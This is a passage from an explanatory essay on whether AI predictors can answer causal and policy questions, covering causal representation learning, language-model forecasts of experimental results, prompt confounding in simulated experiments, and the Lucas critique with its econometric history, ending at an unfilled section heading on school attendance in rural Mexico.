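These theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training, and results in practice have been discouraging. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) tested three causal methods on images from a tunnel with a coloured light, two rotating polarisers and a camera. Five control settings determined each image, and an ordinary network trained with the correct settings could read all five from the images. None of the three causal methods recovered the settings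 consistently. One, which had 60,000 images that included interventions on every setting, scored 0.89 out of 1 on simulated images but 0.29 on real ones. Its causal diagrams also varied widely between runs. Gamella and colleagues suspect that ordinary camera noise was responsible.

High scores can also be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every standard measure of success fails in at least one common setting. When the hidden variables are correlated, one widely used measure can be as high as 0.97 for a representation that hasn't separated them.

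Finding the variables does not answer the planner's question. Klindt and colleagues note that their model must still learn what actions do, and Kori and Russo's conditions apply to that step as they do to the flood log.

### What a predictor could check for itself

A general-purpose predictor with access to many datasets could test some of these assumptions. It could check positivity largely by counting, at least when there are only a few variables. It could also compare the dates of power cuts with weather records, check whether a fitted equation leaves independent errors, and test whether a relationship holds in every city it has data on.

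It could also use one method to check another. Hypothesis A predicts floods on 45% of days with power cuts, and hypothesis B on 17%. If the cuts are unrelated to the weather, old records of 20 days with cuts can distinguish the hypotheses as well as the 20-day trial from the previous section, without risking new floods.

Passing such tests doesn't prove the assumption, though. No check on the log can rule out every unrecorded cause of both pumping and floods, or show that a power cut affects floods only through the pumps. Klindt and colleagues concede that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the hidden variables behind them are Gaussian. A relationship that held in twenty cities may still change in the next one, or when the planner acts.

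*CDFM* (2026) presents a general-purpose model that predicts the causal arrows from a single table of passive data. Its tests include 95 real pairs of variables with known answers, and the paper reports that the model remains effective outside synthetic data. These results are evidence that the model's built-in assumptions suit many systems. But opposite answers fit the flood log equally well, so any arrow the model drew for that log would have to come from those assumptions.

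A planner therefore needs to see the assumptions along with the estimate. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests for this with 174 questions about 139 real datasets. For each question, a system must give an estimate and name its strategy and the variables it controls for, and the benchmark scores the estimate separately from the rest.

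## What a model can learn from written reports of experiments

The flood log has only two columns, but language models train on much more, including clinical trial reports, engineering manuals and accounts of how somebody fixed a broken pump. Much of this text describes what happened after a person deliberately changed something, and often explains why. The data are passive because the model chose none of them, but the people who wrote the text did intervene. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that data from an experiment are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper.

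The causal hierarchy theorem is about records in which nobody intervened. If the city had once set its pumps by coin toss and published the results, anyone who read the report would know the risks under do(on) and do(off) without touching a switch. But the report would have to mention the coin. Suppose the city adds 1,000 coin-toss days to its log of 2,000 ordinary days and doesn't mark which are which:

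| Days in the log | Floods with pumps on | Floods with pumps off |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ordinary days | 36.5% | 17% |
| 1,000 coin-toss days | 22.5% | 45% |
| All 3,000 days, unmarked | 31.8% | 26.3% |

A planner who misread the combined log as showing the effects of pumping would still switch the pumps off, even though a third of the log comes from a perfect experiment. The log doesn't record how the pump settings were chosen, but text often includes this information, in a sentence such as "we assigned the settings at random". LawZero's plan to store text as attributed claims would keep such sentences.

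Pearl argued in 2018 that a system stays at the observational level if it only optimises some property of its data, without reference to the world outside the data. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that written explanations could provide that reference. They also cite Willig and colleagues, who are more sceptical and argue that language models repeat causal facts from their training text but can't generalise from them.

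### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues were the first to show clearly that a passive learner can do more than repeat its training data. They simulated systems of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links and their strengths for every episode. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the others, then worked out which variable to set to make a named target as large as possible. The learner trained only on records of these episodes, by imitating the expert's actions.

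In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E, and the learner had to raise E. A learner that only repeated causal links from its training would have had no reason to use D. This learner earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best ones more often than any of four simpler rules did, two of which relied on correlations alone. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the learner experimented on only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

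The learner had to be able to intervene during the test; follow-up experiments showed that watching the new system was not enough. So it used the records to learn a method for finding out what causes what, and it still had to apply that method to each new system. A similar learner in the city's control room would try the switch to find out what it does, but it couldn't predict the effect beforehand.

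Explanations had a separate effect in another environment, where the learner had to pick the right object from a group that varied in colour, shape and texture. In one set of training records, the rewarded object was always unique in all three ways, so the rewards didn't show which feature mattered. Learners that also trained to predict explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that trained to predict explanations about texture chose by texture. Explanations can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous data, whether or not they are true. If every manual listed the pumps as the cause of the floods, a model could learn hypothesis B in the same way.

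Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. They gave it four worked examples in which the feature that mattered was one of two, such as colour or shape, followed by a new case in which a third feature mattered. Chinchilla could solve the new case only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

These systems were small and had no feedback loops, and the expert's behaviour was optimal or nearly optimal. Ordinary text, by contrast, contains many badly designed experiments. Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train by acting to develop more robust causal strategies than models that only learn passively.

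### Predicting the results of new experiments

Planners often can't run an experiment and want a number now. For them, a model's usefulness depends on whether it can predict the result of a new experiment from reports of past ones.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects, and asked GPT-4 to simulate how such samples would respond to each version of the survey. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so could not have been in the training data.

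Forecasts can correlate highly with the true effects and still get their sizes wrong. If three policies cut flooding by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, forecasts of 5, 10 and 15 points correlate perfectly with the truth, but a city that relied on them would overspend. GPT-4's raw predictions systematically overestimated the effects.

GPT-4 also did worse on interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another, as the benefit of pumping depends on rain. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

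By late 2026, the forecasts had become good enough to be useful for size as well as direction. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. She asked for the size of each effect and compared the answers with results that first appeared in 2026. The full sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Errors here are in standard deviations of the outcome:

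| Forecast | Median error | Mean error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

For a yes-or-no outcome as common as the city's floods, an error of 0.053 standard deviations is about 2.3 percentage points. The forecast sizes were roughly right on average, with a slope of 0.86 between forecasts and results, where 1 would be ideal. Vivalt also asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

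To keep models from remembering the results, Vivalt tested each one only on papers released after its training cutoff, without web access, and excluded papers whose findings had come out early in talks or abstracts. She also required the models to report any result they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept but did recognise some results from papers she had excluded, so the check could detect leaks. Every model still beat the simple average after she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the ones that model had forecast best.

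Most effects in the sample are small, so small errors are easier to achieve. A forecaster who always answered zero would have a mean squared error of 0.040, and Astra eliminates a little under half of that error. Vivalt's method also selects for well-described studies. She started with 14,103 questions, and most had no matching number in the eventual paper. Studies with longer plans tended to be easier to forecast.

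Simulating people's answers is a less reliable way to estimate effects. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in a trial of 11 messages about climate change. Three small, older language models predicted each person's answers with an average error of 24 to 26 points out of 100, close to the 23 or 24 points for regressions fitted to human data. But their errors on the treatment effects were roughly 9 points, compared with roughly 4 for the regressions.

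Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased the error on the treatment effect in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Li and Ji also found that the models' simulated answers linked actions too closely to beliefs. The correlation was 0.39 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.11 among the real participants. The models were apparently better at predicting what people who worry about the climate are like than at predicting what a message would get them to do.

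### Why a simulated experiment can be confounded

Part of the problem is how researchers phrase the question. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023, revised late 2025) compared simulated and real shoppers, varying the prices of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice their usual level. About 1,000 people said whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price, and as expected, fewer said yes at higher prices. GPT-4o-mini, given one price at a time, produced a demand curve that rose and then fell as the price increased. The curve kept that shape even without the unusual price of zero.

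To find out why, they asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for a competing brand and for the shopper's last purchase, as well as a later expiry date. These things probably go together in ordinary shopping data, since an expensive carton of milk is more likely to be in an expensive shop. But an experiment changes the price of one carton and leaves the rest of the shop alone. Changing the price in the prompt also changed other details of the imagined situation, so the simulated purchases reflected more than the price.

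This is again the difference between P(Y | X = x) and P(Y | do(x)). A model with complete information about the city's pumps should put the chance of a flood at 36.5% given only that they are running, but at 22.5% given that a coin toss switched them on. Gui and Toubia call a prompt ambiguous if it could stand for either question. No single answer to such a prompt can be right for both, however advanced the model.

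Adding details to the prompt can reduce these errors but also create new ones. Age, income and other personal details improved the simulated demand curve without fully correcting it. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also specified the price of a competing product, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise, although real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In a test with up to 30 personal details, the first few reduced the error and later ones increased it.

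Gui and Toubia's remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt. They tell the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer doesn't know this. They also ask the model to predict the customer's behaviour instead of playing the customer. The revised prompt reduced the error for every model they tried, by between 1% and more than 60%.

For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 0.532 with the original prompt to 0.397 with the description. Both errors are large, since always answering 50% would give an error of at most 0.5. Further training on the human survey helped much more. On kinds of product absent from this training, the error was 0.134 with the original prompt and 0.113 with the description. When Gui and Toubia added Amazon purchase histories, which come from no experiment, to the training data, these errors rose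 to 0.233 and 0.120. As with the unmarked flood log, the extra data raised the error much more when nothing marked which records came from the experiment.

More capable models have the same problem with the original question. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the demand test on five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. All five failed with the plain prompt and succeeded once the prompt described the random prices. GPT-4o's written reasoning treated a price of zero as a mistake under the plain prompt, but accepted that the product was free when given the description. Describing the experiment is not always enough. In a crowdfunding game where investors had to infer a project's quality from the inventor's choices, GPT-4o still got the direction of the main effect wrong until the prompt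 also included instructions on how to reason.

A simpler precaution is to ask the simulated shopper about something the treatment can't have changed, such as what they paid last time. If the answer shifts with the treatment, the simulated groups differ in more than the treatment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) proposes this check and finds such shifts in simulated surveys and in longer conversations with simulated users. It recommends treating simulated experiments as observational by default. Even if a simulation passes the check, the estimated effect may be wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses using results from real participants to correct the simulated ones, which requires running at least part of the real experiment.

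Vivalt's forecasts mostly avoid this ambiguity because she specifies the treatment, the comparison group and the outcome in her questions. A planner can do the same by asking what would happen if the city decided by coin toss whether to run the pumps, instead of asking what happens on a day when they are running.

### Interventions nobody has tried

A model that has read many reports of experiments can answer a good number of what-if questions without running an experiment. The easiest are about things that people have often tried in similar conditions. For a new place, the model may have to adjust the published result. Suppose the second city from the previous section, which differs from the first only in how often it rains heavily, publishes a trial in which pumping cuts floods from 66% of days to 33%, a benefit of 33 percentage points compared with 22.5 in the first city. A model can reweight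 the results to get the right answer for the first city if the report separates heavy rain from light, but if the report gives only totals, the model has to get the breakdown elsewhere.

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, found that training on past experiments improves a model's predictions more when the new experiment is closer to the past ones. They fine-tuned a model on data from 210 experiments with about 400,000 participants. Its predictions improved by 26% on entirely new studies and by 71% on new conditions in a study when it had already been trained on some of that study's other conditions.

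The effects of an untried intervention can be easy to predict if it only combines mechanisms that people understand. Engineers can calculate the flow through a pump that nobody has built yet, and a model that has learned their equations can do the same. The effects of paying every household in a city to store rainwater and release it on request are much harder to predict. Small trials might show how a few dozen volunteers behave in their first year, but not how the whole city would behave after ten. Rival hypotheses about the citywide response could fit every existing report, and a model's choice between them would come from its prior.

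Good scores on past experiments don't show how far a planner can trust a model here. Vivalt could only score forecasts about interventions that researchers went on to try, and researchers mostly try things they expect to help. Few of the effects in her sample were harmful, so her results give little evidence about whether the models would correctly predict that a policy is harmful. She suggests concentrating new research where the models' ranges are widest. That makes sense for the kinds of intervention she studied, but nobody has checked whether the ranges widen enough for interventions unlike any tried before.

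## Why economic models failed when policy changed

When everyone in a city knows about a policy, they may respond in ways that a trial with a few dozen volunteers never shows. Economists faced this problem on a national scale in the 1970s, when they used models fitted to past records to advise governments on untried policies. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models could not support such advice, however well they forecast.

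### From forecasting to advice

The largest of these models had hundreds of equations for spending, investment, wages and prices. To make a forecast, an economist entered the tax rates and money supply that seemed likely and ran the equations forward. To advise on a policy, the economist entered different tax rates and ran the same equations again. If the equations are fixed and the forecasts are accurate, the policy advice seems equally reliable.

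Economists used this method to study the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Lucas traces its place in the models to a 1955 version of Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger's model. By the 1970s economists were running the models under a range of hypothetical policies and plotting the average inflation and unemployment from each run. The plots seemed to show that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation.

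Lucas noticed that forecasters didn't treat their equations as fixed. They rarely used data from 1929 to 1946, though it was easy to get, and they often re-estimated their equations. When an equation's errors had the same sign for several quarters, they shifted its constant term by the average error. Lucas thought this was sensible and credited it with much of their success. But if the coefficients drift at random, a model that forecasts next quarter well can still be worthless for forecasting the distant future.

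Thomas Sargent was less generous about the forecasts. In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality* (1976), he wrote that nobody had ever claimed that the leading models (Wharton, MPS and DRI) predicted unemployment better than the most naive theory in which only unexpected inflation matters. Lucas's argument doesn't depend on who was right, because it applies even to a model with a perfect forecasting record.

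### A trade-off that disappears

Suppose that unemployment, in percent, follows this equation:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than firms expected, each firm mistakes part of the rise for strong demand for its own product and hires more people. If everybody expected the inflation, nobody is misled and unemployment is 5%.

Now suppose that for many years inflation has varied around 2%, and people have always expected 2%. The records then fit a simpler equation exactly:

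unemployment = 7 − inflation

An economist who fits a model to these records will tell the government that 4% inflation brings 3% unemployment. The government tries it, and people take a year to adjust their expectations:

| Year | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment, fitted model | Actual unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 3% | 5% |
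| 4 | 4% | 2% | 5% | 7% |

In year 2 the policy looks like a success. By year 3 unemployment is back at its old rate and inflation has doubled. When the government abandons the policy in year 4, unemployment rises to 7% and stays there until people expect 2% inflation again.

If the government had kept inflation near 4%, forecasters would have re-estimated the equation as unemployment = 9 − inflation. Their forecasts would have been accurate again for as long as people expected 4% inflation. But the new equation implies that the government can get 3% unemployment by raising inflation to 6%, which is the same mistake as before. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls the belief in such a trade-off a classic example of the fallacy Lucas described.

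In Lucas's own version the slope can change too. Sellers work in many separate markets, and each sees only the price of its own goods. Let τ² be the variance of prices between markets and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The best guess for a seller who sees an unexpected price rise is that a share

τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of it is particular to that market. Output responds only to this share. If the two variances are equal, the share is one half. A government that tried to stimulate the economy with frequent surprises might triple σ², and the share would fall to one quarter. Each further surprise would then have half its former effect.

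### Why the coefficients depend on the policy

Lucas writes the standard approach as

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ, e<sub>t</sub>)

Here y is the state of the economy, x stands for outside influences, including policy, e is chance, and θ is the list of coefficients. Economists estimated θ from past data, then changed x and kept θ the same. But the equations describe the decisions of households and firms, which depended on what they expected x to be. If x starts to follow a different rule and people know it, they will decide differently, so θ will change.

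He proposes writing the rule into the model. Let λ describe the rule and η its random part:

x<sub>t</sub> = G(y<sub>t</sub>, λ, η<sub>t</sub>)

y<sub>t+1</sub> = F(y<sub>t</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>, θ(λ), e<sub>t</sub>)

A change of policy is now a change in λ, and it affects the economy both through x and through θ(λ). In the example, λ is the government's usual inflation rate and the constant term is 5 + λ, so the constant term rose from 7 to 9 when λ rose from 2 to 4. A policy regime is a period in which a decision-maker follows one rule that others have come to expect. Data from one regime can show θ only at that regime's λ, but a planner who wants to compare rules needs the whole function.

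Lucas concluded that simulations with the existing models "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about the results of alternative policies. His argument does not support a conclusion that strong. It gives a reason to expect the parameters θ to change, but whether they change enough to make a particular simulation unreliable depends on the policy.

### Tax cuts and tax credits

His example about consumer spending starts from Milton Friedman's theory that people spend a fixed fraction of their permanent income, the steady income they think they can count on. Suppose the fraction k is 0.9, and people value a dollar next year at β = 0.95 of a dollar today. They can't observe permanent income, so they estimate it from past income, giving each year w = 0.6 times the weight of the year after it. John Muth had shown that such weights are the best possible if income is the sum of a slowly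 drifting part and a temporary part. A model that predicts spending from past income will then fit the data extremely well.

Now the government cuts everybody's taxes by $1,000 a year and announces that the cut is permanent. Permanent income rises by $1,000 and spending rises at once by $900. The fitted equation puts the first-year rise at

k(1 − βw) × $1,000 = 0.9 × 0.43 × $1,000 = $387

The model predicts $592 for the second year and gets close to $900 only after several more years, because it assumes people will respond to the extra money as they used to respond to any unexplained rise in income.

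If the government instead announces a single payment of $1,000, permanent income rises by only $50 and spending by $45, but the fitted equation again predicts $387. The same coefficient is too low for one policy and far too high for the other, and re-estimating it on the old data would not help. The error does not always fade with time, either. Lucas shows that if a tax cut grows at a steady rate every year, the forecast is generally wrong by a constant proportion in the long run.

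The American tax rebates of 2008 look like the second case. In *The Lucas Critique and Monetary Policy*, John Taylor (2013) estimated that a dollar of ordinary after-tax income initially raised spending by about 21 cents. His estimate for a dollar of rebate was about 5 cents, with a margin of error that included zero.

In the investment example, ignoring expectations makes a policy look too *weak*. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how tax policy affects firms' purchases of equipment, assuming that firms expect every tax change to last. But governments often introduce an investment tax credit to get firms to buy sooner, and the credit does this best if firms expect it to end.

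Take a machine that costs $100 and loses 15% of its value in a year, and a credit of 10%. Lucas uses a cost of capital of 14%. The cost of having the machine for a year is the price after the credit, plus 14%, minus the value of what is left. That value depends on whether next year's buyers will get the credit. Leaving out the tax on profits, which scales all these costs alike:

| What firms expect | Cost in a year with the credit | Cost in a year without it | Difference |
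|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the policy is now, it will last | $26.10 | $29.00 | $2.90 |
| The credit lasts a year, then stays off for five years on average | $17.60 | $30.70 | $13.10 |
| The credit comes every other year | $17.60 | $37.50 | $19.90 |

In the last row, firms put off buying in the years without the credit because they know machines will be cheaper next year. The capital firms want varies in proportion to this cost, so switching the credit on has about 4.5 times the effect in the second row as in the first, and about 7 times in the third. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected the 4.5 to be somewhat smaller under more realistic delays. He also said nobody could work out the true effect of the 1962 credit without knowing what rule firms thought the government was following, which was hard to determine because the policy was new.

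### Haavelmo and Marschak

Lucas said that the founders of econometrics had anticipated most of his criticisms. Trygve Haavelmo gives the example of a car on a flat, dry road in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, a chapter of his 1944 book-length paper on probability in econometrics. Tests would give a very accurate relation between the position of the accelerator and the car's top speed. A driver could rely on this relation, but it would fail as soon as any working part of the car changed. Haavelmo says that such a relation has little *autonomy*. The laws of friction and heat have much more, because they hold for some parts of the car even when others change.

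Haavelmo also distinguishes a factor's potential influence from its factual influence. A factor has potential influence if changing it would change the outcome, and factual influence in a set of data if its variations account for some of what happened. In the Phillips curve example, expected inflation had a large potential influence, but it stayed at 2%, so it had no factual influence. An economist who tested it on those data would have dropped it from the equation. He warns that economists who simplify a theory in this way discard what they would need to explain a later break in the data.

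In one of his examples, banks raise the interest rate whenever they lend out more than people save. The excess lending also pushes prices up, so records from such a period show interest rates and prices rising together. In his model, prices fall if the banks set the rate above the level at which lending equals saving, even though the records might suggest that higher rates cause higher prices. The relation in the records lasts only as long as the banks follow their rule.

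In a 1941 funding request, Jakob Marschak distinguished predicting events that nobody controls from estimating the effects of a government policy. He wrote that the coefficients for the two purposes are often quite different in size (quoted in Bjerkholt, 2010, *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference*). He later compared the economist's aims to an engineer's and the economist's data to a meteorologist's.

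A simplified version of an example from Haavelmo's 1943 article shows how much a forecast can differ from the effect of a policy. People spend 60 cents of each extra dollar of income, plus or minus a random amount. Total income is consumer spending plus investment, and investment varies at random by as much as the random part of spending. A rise in income is then partly the result of people deciding to spend more, so if income turns out a dollar higher than usual, the best forecast is that spending is 80 cents higher. But if the government raises income by a dollar, spending rises by only 60 cents. A forecaster needs only the 0.8, which a simple regression gives, but a planner needs the 0.6, and to find it has to know something about how spending and income affect each other.

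This was hard to explain in the notation of the time. At a Pontifical Academy of Sciences meeting, published as *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that a parameter, rather than the expected value of y for a given x, may be what stays the same under a new economic regime. The published reply was that it was unclear what else the equation could give. In Pearl's notation, the 0.8 describes E(spending | income) and the 0.6 describes E(spending | do(income)).

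### Two theories that fit one regime

Sargent proved that, in general, no amount of data from one regime can show whether people's expectations matter. His proof appeared in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, a 1975 working paper that a journal published in 1976. The result covers any two series, such as unemployment and the money supply, from an economy that runs steadily under one policy rule.

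Suppose that a central bank fights unemployment by the following rule, which everybody knows:

inflation = 2 + 0.5 × (last year's unemployment − 5) + surprise

The surprise is a random number that averages zero. Consider two theories of unemployment, each with some further random variation:

- Only surprises matter: unemployment = 5 − surprise
- Inflation itself matters, and unemployment persists: unemployment = 4.5 + 0.5 × last year's unemployment − inflation

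If the bank follows its rule, these are the same equation, because solving the rule for the surprise and substituting the result into the first theory gives the second. The two theories therefore fit the data equally well every year, and a Bayesian's odds between them would never change, as with hypotheses A and B about the flood log.

The two theories lead to different advice. Suppose the bank wants unemployment of 4%. If the second theory is true, the bank can achieve this on average with the rule inflation = 0.5 + 0.5 × last year's unemployment, and inflation will settle at around 2.5%. If the first theory is true, people will expect whatever inflation this rule produces, so unemployment will stay at 5% on average and inflation will rise from 2% to 3%.

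A few years under the new rule would show which theory is right. Sargent concludes that evidence has to come from changes of regime over time or differences between countries, and that without such evidence there is "no hope" of settling the matter. He and Salih Neftci compared American data from before and after regime changes and found what he described as fragmentary support for the first theory.

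The central bank in this example is also running a randomised experiment, because the surprises are random. The records show that each extra point of surprise inflation lowers unemployment by one point, as both theories predict. So an experiment can correctly measure the effect of a surprise without showing what happens when people know the rule.

### How this differs from confounding

In the flood log, the operators' habits made the pumps look harmful but did not change the pumps' effect on flooding. In heavy rain with the pumps on, the chance of a flood was 0.4 whether they were switched on by an operator's choice or a coin toss. In Haavelmo's banking example, a new interest-rate rule similarly leaves his equations for savers and firms unchanged.

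In Lucas's examples the mechanism itself changes, because people in the system anticipate the policy. Imagine that residents of the city clear the drains outside their homes because they can't be sure that the pumps will run. A trial that switches the pumps on by coin toss gives a flood risk of 22.5% with the pumps on. The city then announces that it will pump every day, and the residents stop clearing their drains. If this raises the risk in heavy rain with the pumps on from 0.4 to 0.6, the overall risk is

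0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

This is worse than the 27% under the operators. The trial had no hidden confounder, and it correctly measured the effect of switching the pumps on for a day. It couldn't measure the effect of promising to pump every day, because residents couldn't predict the coin flips, so they kept clearing their drains.

Lucas's argument suggests that replacing an equation that describes a policy in a structural causal model may change the other equations, because people know about the policy and adjust to it. The model can be repaired by adding a variable for the policy rule, with an arrow from the rule to people's expectations and another from their expectations to their actions. The effect of the rule is then an ordinary interventional question. But in records from one regime, this variable has only one value, so the data contain no comparison between rules. Similarly,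 if the operators always pumped, their log contains no record of heavy rain without pumping.

### Whether modelling expectations is enough

Bengio and colleagues assume that the past and the future share mechanisms. This assumption fails for the equation unemployment = 7 − inflation, which stops holding when policy changes. The equation with expected inflation still holds after the change, so the assumption can be true in the Phillips curve example if the model includes expectations. The predictor they propose could also evaluate causal models in which expectations are latent variables.

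Lucas thought that this approach could work. In the consumption example, a forecaster who knows Friedman's theory and the announced tax policy can calculate the $900 and the $45 without having seen either policy before. But he argued that people's responses are predictable only when they and the forecaster have the same view of what the government is doing. If a government makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people work out the new rule slowly and in ways that nobody can forecast. Governments that want to predict how citizens will respond therefore have to tell them what the policy is.

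A model with expectations also needs an equation for how people form them, and that equation can change too. The people in the first table expect last year's inflation to continue. This works well enough while inflation is steady, but a government could exploit it by raising inflation by two points every year, and people would presumably notice. Muth's hypothesis of rational expectations avoids this problem by assuming that people's expectations match the true probabilities under whatever rule is in force. An economist can then work out how behaviour changes under an untried rule. But this is a strong assumption, especially for the first years of a new policy.

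Even economists who include expectations in their models can't always tell which model is right from data on a single policy regime. In *What We Don't Know About the Monetary Transmission Mechanism*, Beyer and Farmer show that two such models fit the data from one regime equally well but imply different optimal policies. People may also expect the policy rule to change, for example after an election. Davig and Leeper (2007) find that allowing for random changes in the rule can fundamentally alter how an economy behaves.

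Haavelmo had already said that autonomy is relative, since any set of equations might follow from a more basic set that survives more kinds of change. Deciding which equations will survive a given change is, in his words, "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art". Lucas similarly expected that a more general theory would one day absorb Friedman's theory of consumption.

A predictor trained on the records of many countries has an advantage over an economist with data from one, because its data cover more policy rules. The advantage comes from the number of different rules, so a century of daily figures under one rule wouldn't provide it. The predictor can learn from many cases of a familiar policy, such as a central bank adopting an inflation target. But if no government has ever announced a rule, the predictor needs a theory of what people will come to expect under it, and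 the records can't show whether that theory will be right.

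## How large those failures were, and how economists answer policy questions now

Many of the economists Lucas criticised thought that policy changes usually altered their models' coefficients too little to spoil a forecast. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzón-Fuchs and colleagues, 2017) collects their replies. Franco Modigliani, who contributed to the Federal Reserve's own model, said his objection was "not one of principles, but of applications". Alan Blinder accepted Lucas's logic but had seen no persuasive evidence that the problem was large.

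### Why the forecasts of the 1970s missed

In the 1970s, the big American models predicted too little inflation and didn't predict that inflation and unemployment would rise together. US consumer prices rose by about 11% in 1974, and unemployment reached 9% in May 1975. According to the old trade-off between the two, inflation that high should have come with unusually low unemployment. Lucas and Sargent called the models' errors "econometric failure on a grand scale", and argued that the misleading predictions had encouraged inflationary policies.

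Lawrence Klein blamed food and oil prices. When he simulated extra government spending in the Wharton model, which grew out of his own work, he got the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment. When he simulated a jump in food or fuel prices, both rose. Otto Eckstein ran six scenarios through the DRI model, including changes in monetary policy, a devaluation of the dollar and the end of price controls. Only the rise in energy prices reproduced both high inflation and high unemployment.

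If Klein and Eckstein were right, the coefficients were mostly sound and the models lacked an input. Klein later explained that many people had overlooked oil because it made up only a tiny share of national output. A model can fail in this way even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to policy.

Klein and Eckstein ran their simulations after they knew what had happened, which makes a good fit less impressive. Even the enlarged Wharton model of mid-1975 had what Klein called a "moderate" forecast error. But Lucas's explanation was no better tested. Stanley Fischer wrote to Lucas that nobody had made an empirical connection between the bad forecasts and the critique. Lucas thought there was "a mountain of evidence", but Fischer dismissed this as only examples.

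### The change of policy in October 1979

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979. In October the Fed switched from targeting interest rates to targeting the money supply, and it tightened policy sharply. If the critique mattered in practice, the coefficients should have changed.

Olivier Blanchard tested this in 1984. He took the DRI model's Phillips curve as its builders had estimated it in 1978, then re-estimated it with one more year of data at a time. The coefficients hardly changed, and he found "little evidence of a direct effect" of the new policy until at least 1982. When he did the same with an equation from the Fed's model that linked short-term and long-term interest rates, expectations did seem to have changed. A plausible reason is that bond traders bet on future policy every day, while many wages stay fixed for a year or more.

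Blanchard cautioned that the first result could mean that people had gone on forming expectations in the old way, or that expectations had never had much influence on wages. Blinder's test had a similar result. He used past inflation as a stand-in for expected inflation and found no significant change in its coefficients between 1955 and 1987.

The cost of bringing inflation down lets us compare prediction and outcome more directly. If people had believed the Fed and immediately expected lower inflation, the cost should have been close to zero. Robert Gordon and Stephen King estimated in 1982, from older data, that each point of lower inflation would cost about 4.3% of a year's output. Later studies found that the actual cost was close to what estimates from the late 1970s had implied. Benjamin Friedman (1983), in *Recent Perspectives in and on Macroeconomics*, concluded that this costly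 disinflation contradicted the central policy promise of Lucas's school.

Bennett McCallum objected that the critique is about policy changes that people believe in. If people doubted that the Fed would persist, they had no reason to lower their inflation expectations. This could well be true, but it is hard to test without a separate measure of what people believed. It also doesn't help planners much, because a planner in 1979 would have needed to know beforehand whether people would believe the Fed.

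The tests also gave conflicting results. John Taylor found in 1984 that the Phillips curve had shifted, though he put little trust in the result because his sample was so small. Gordon and King thought adding one year at a time was a weak method for the same reason. Jesper Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which policy changes do shift the coefficients, and found that a standard test often missed the shift in samples of realistic length. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, argued that past changes in American policy were too small to move the coefficients much, even if people look ahead. If either is right, a model that passed the test in 1979 could still fail after a larger change.

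So the critique seems to have been right about some equations, such as the one for interest rates, but unimportant for others over periods of a few years. Chatelain and Ralf (2020) argue in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* that economists overreacted. They think Lucas and his followers stretched valid points into false general claims, which delayed practical work on stabilising the economy by at least a decade.

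### School attendance in rural Mexico

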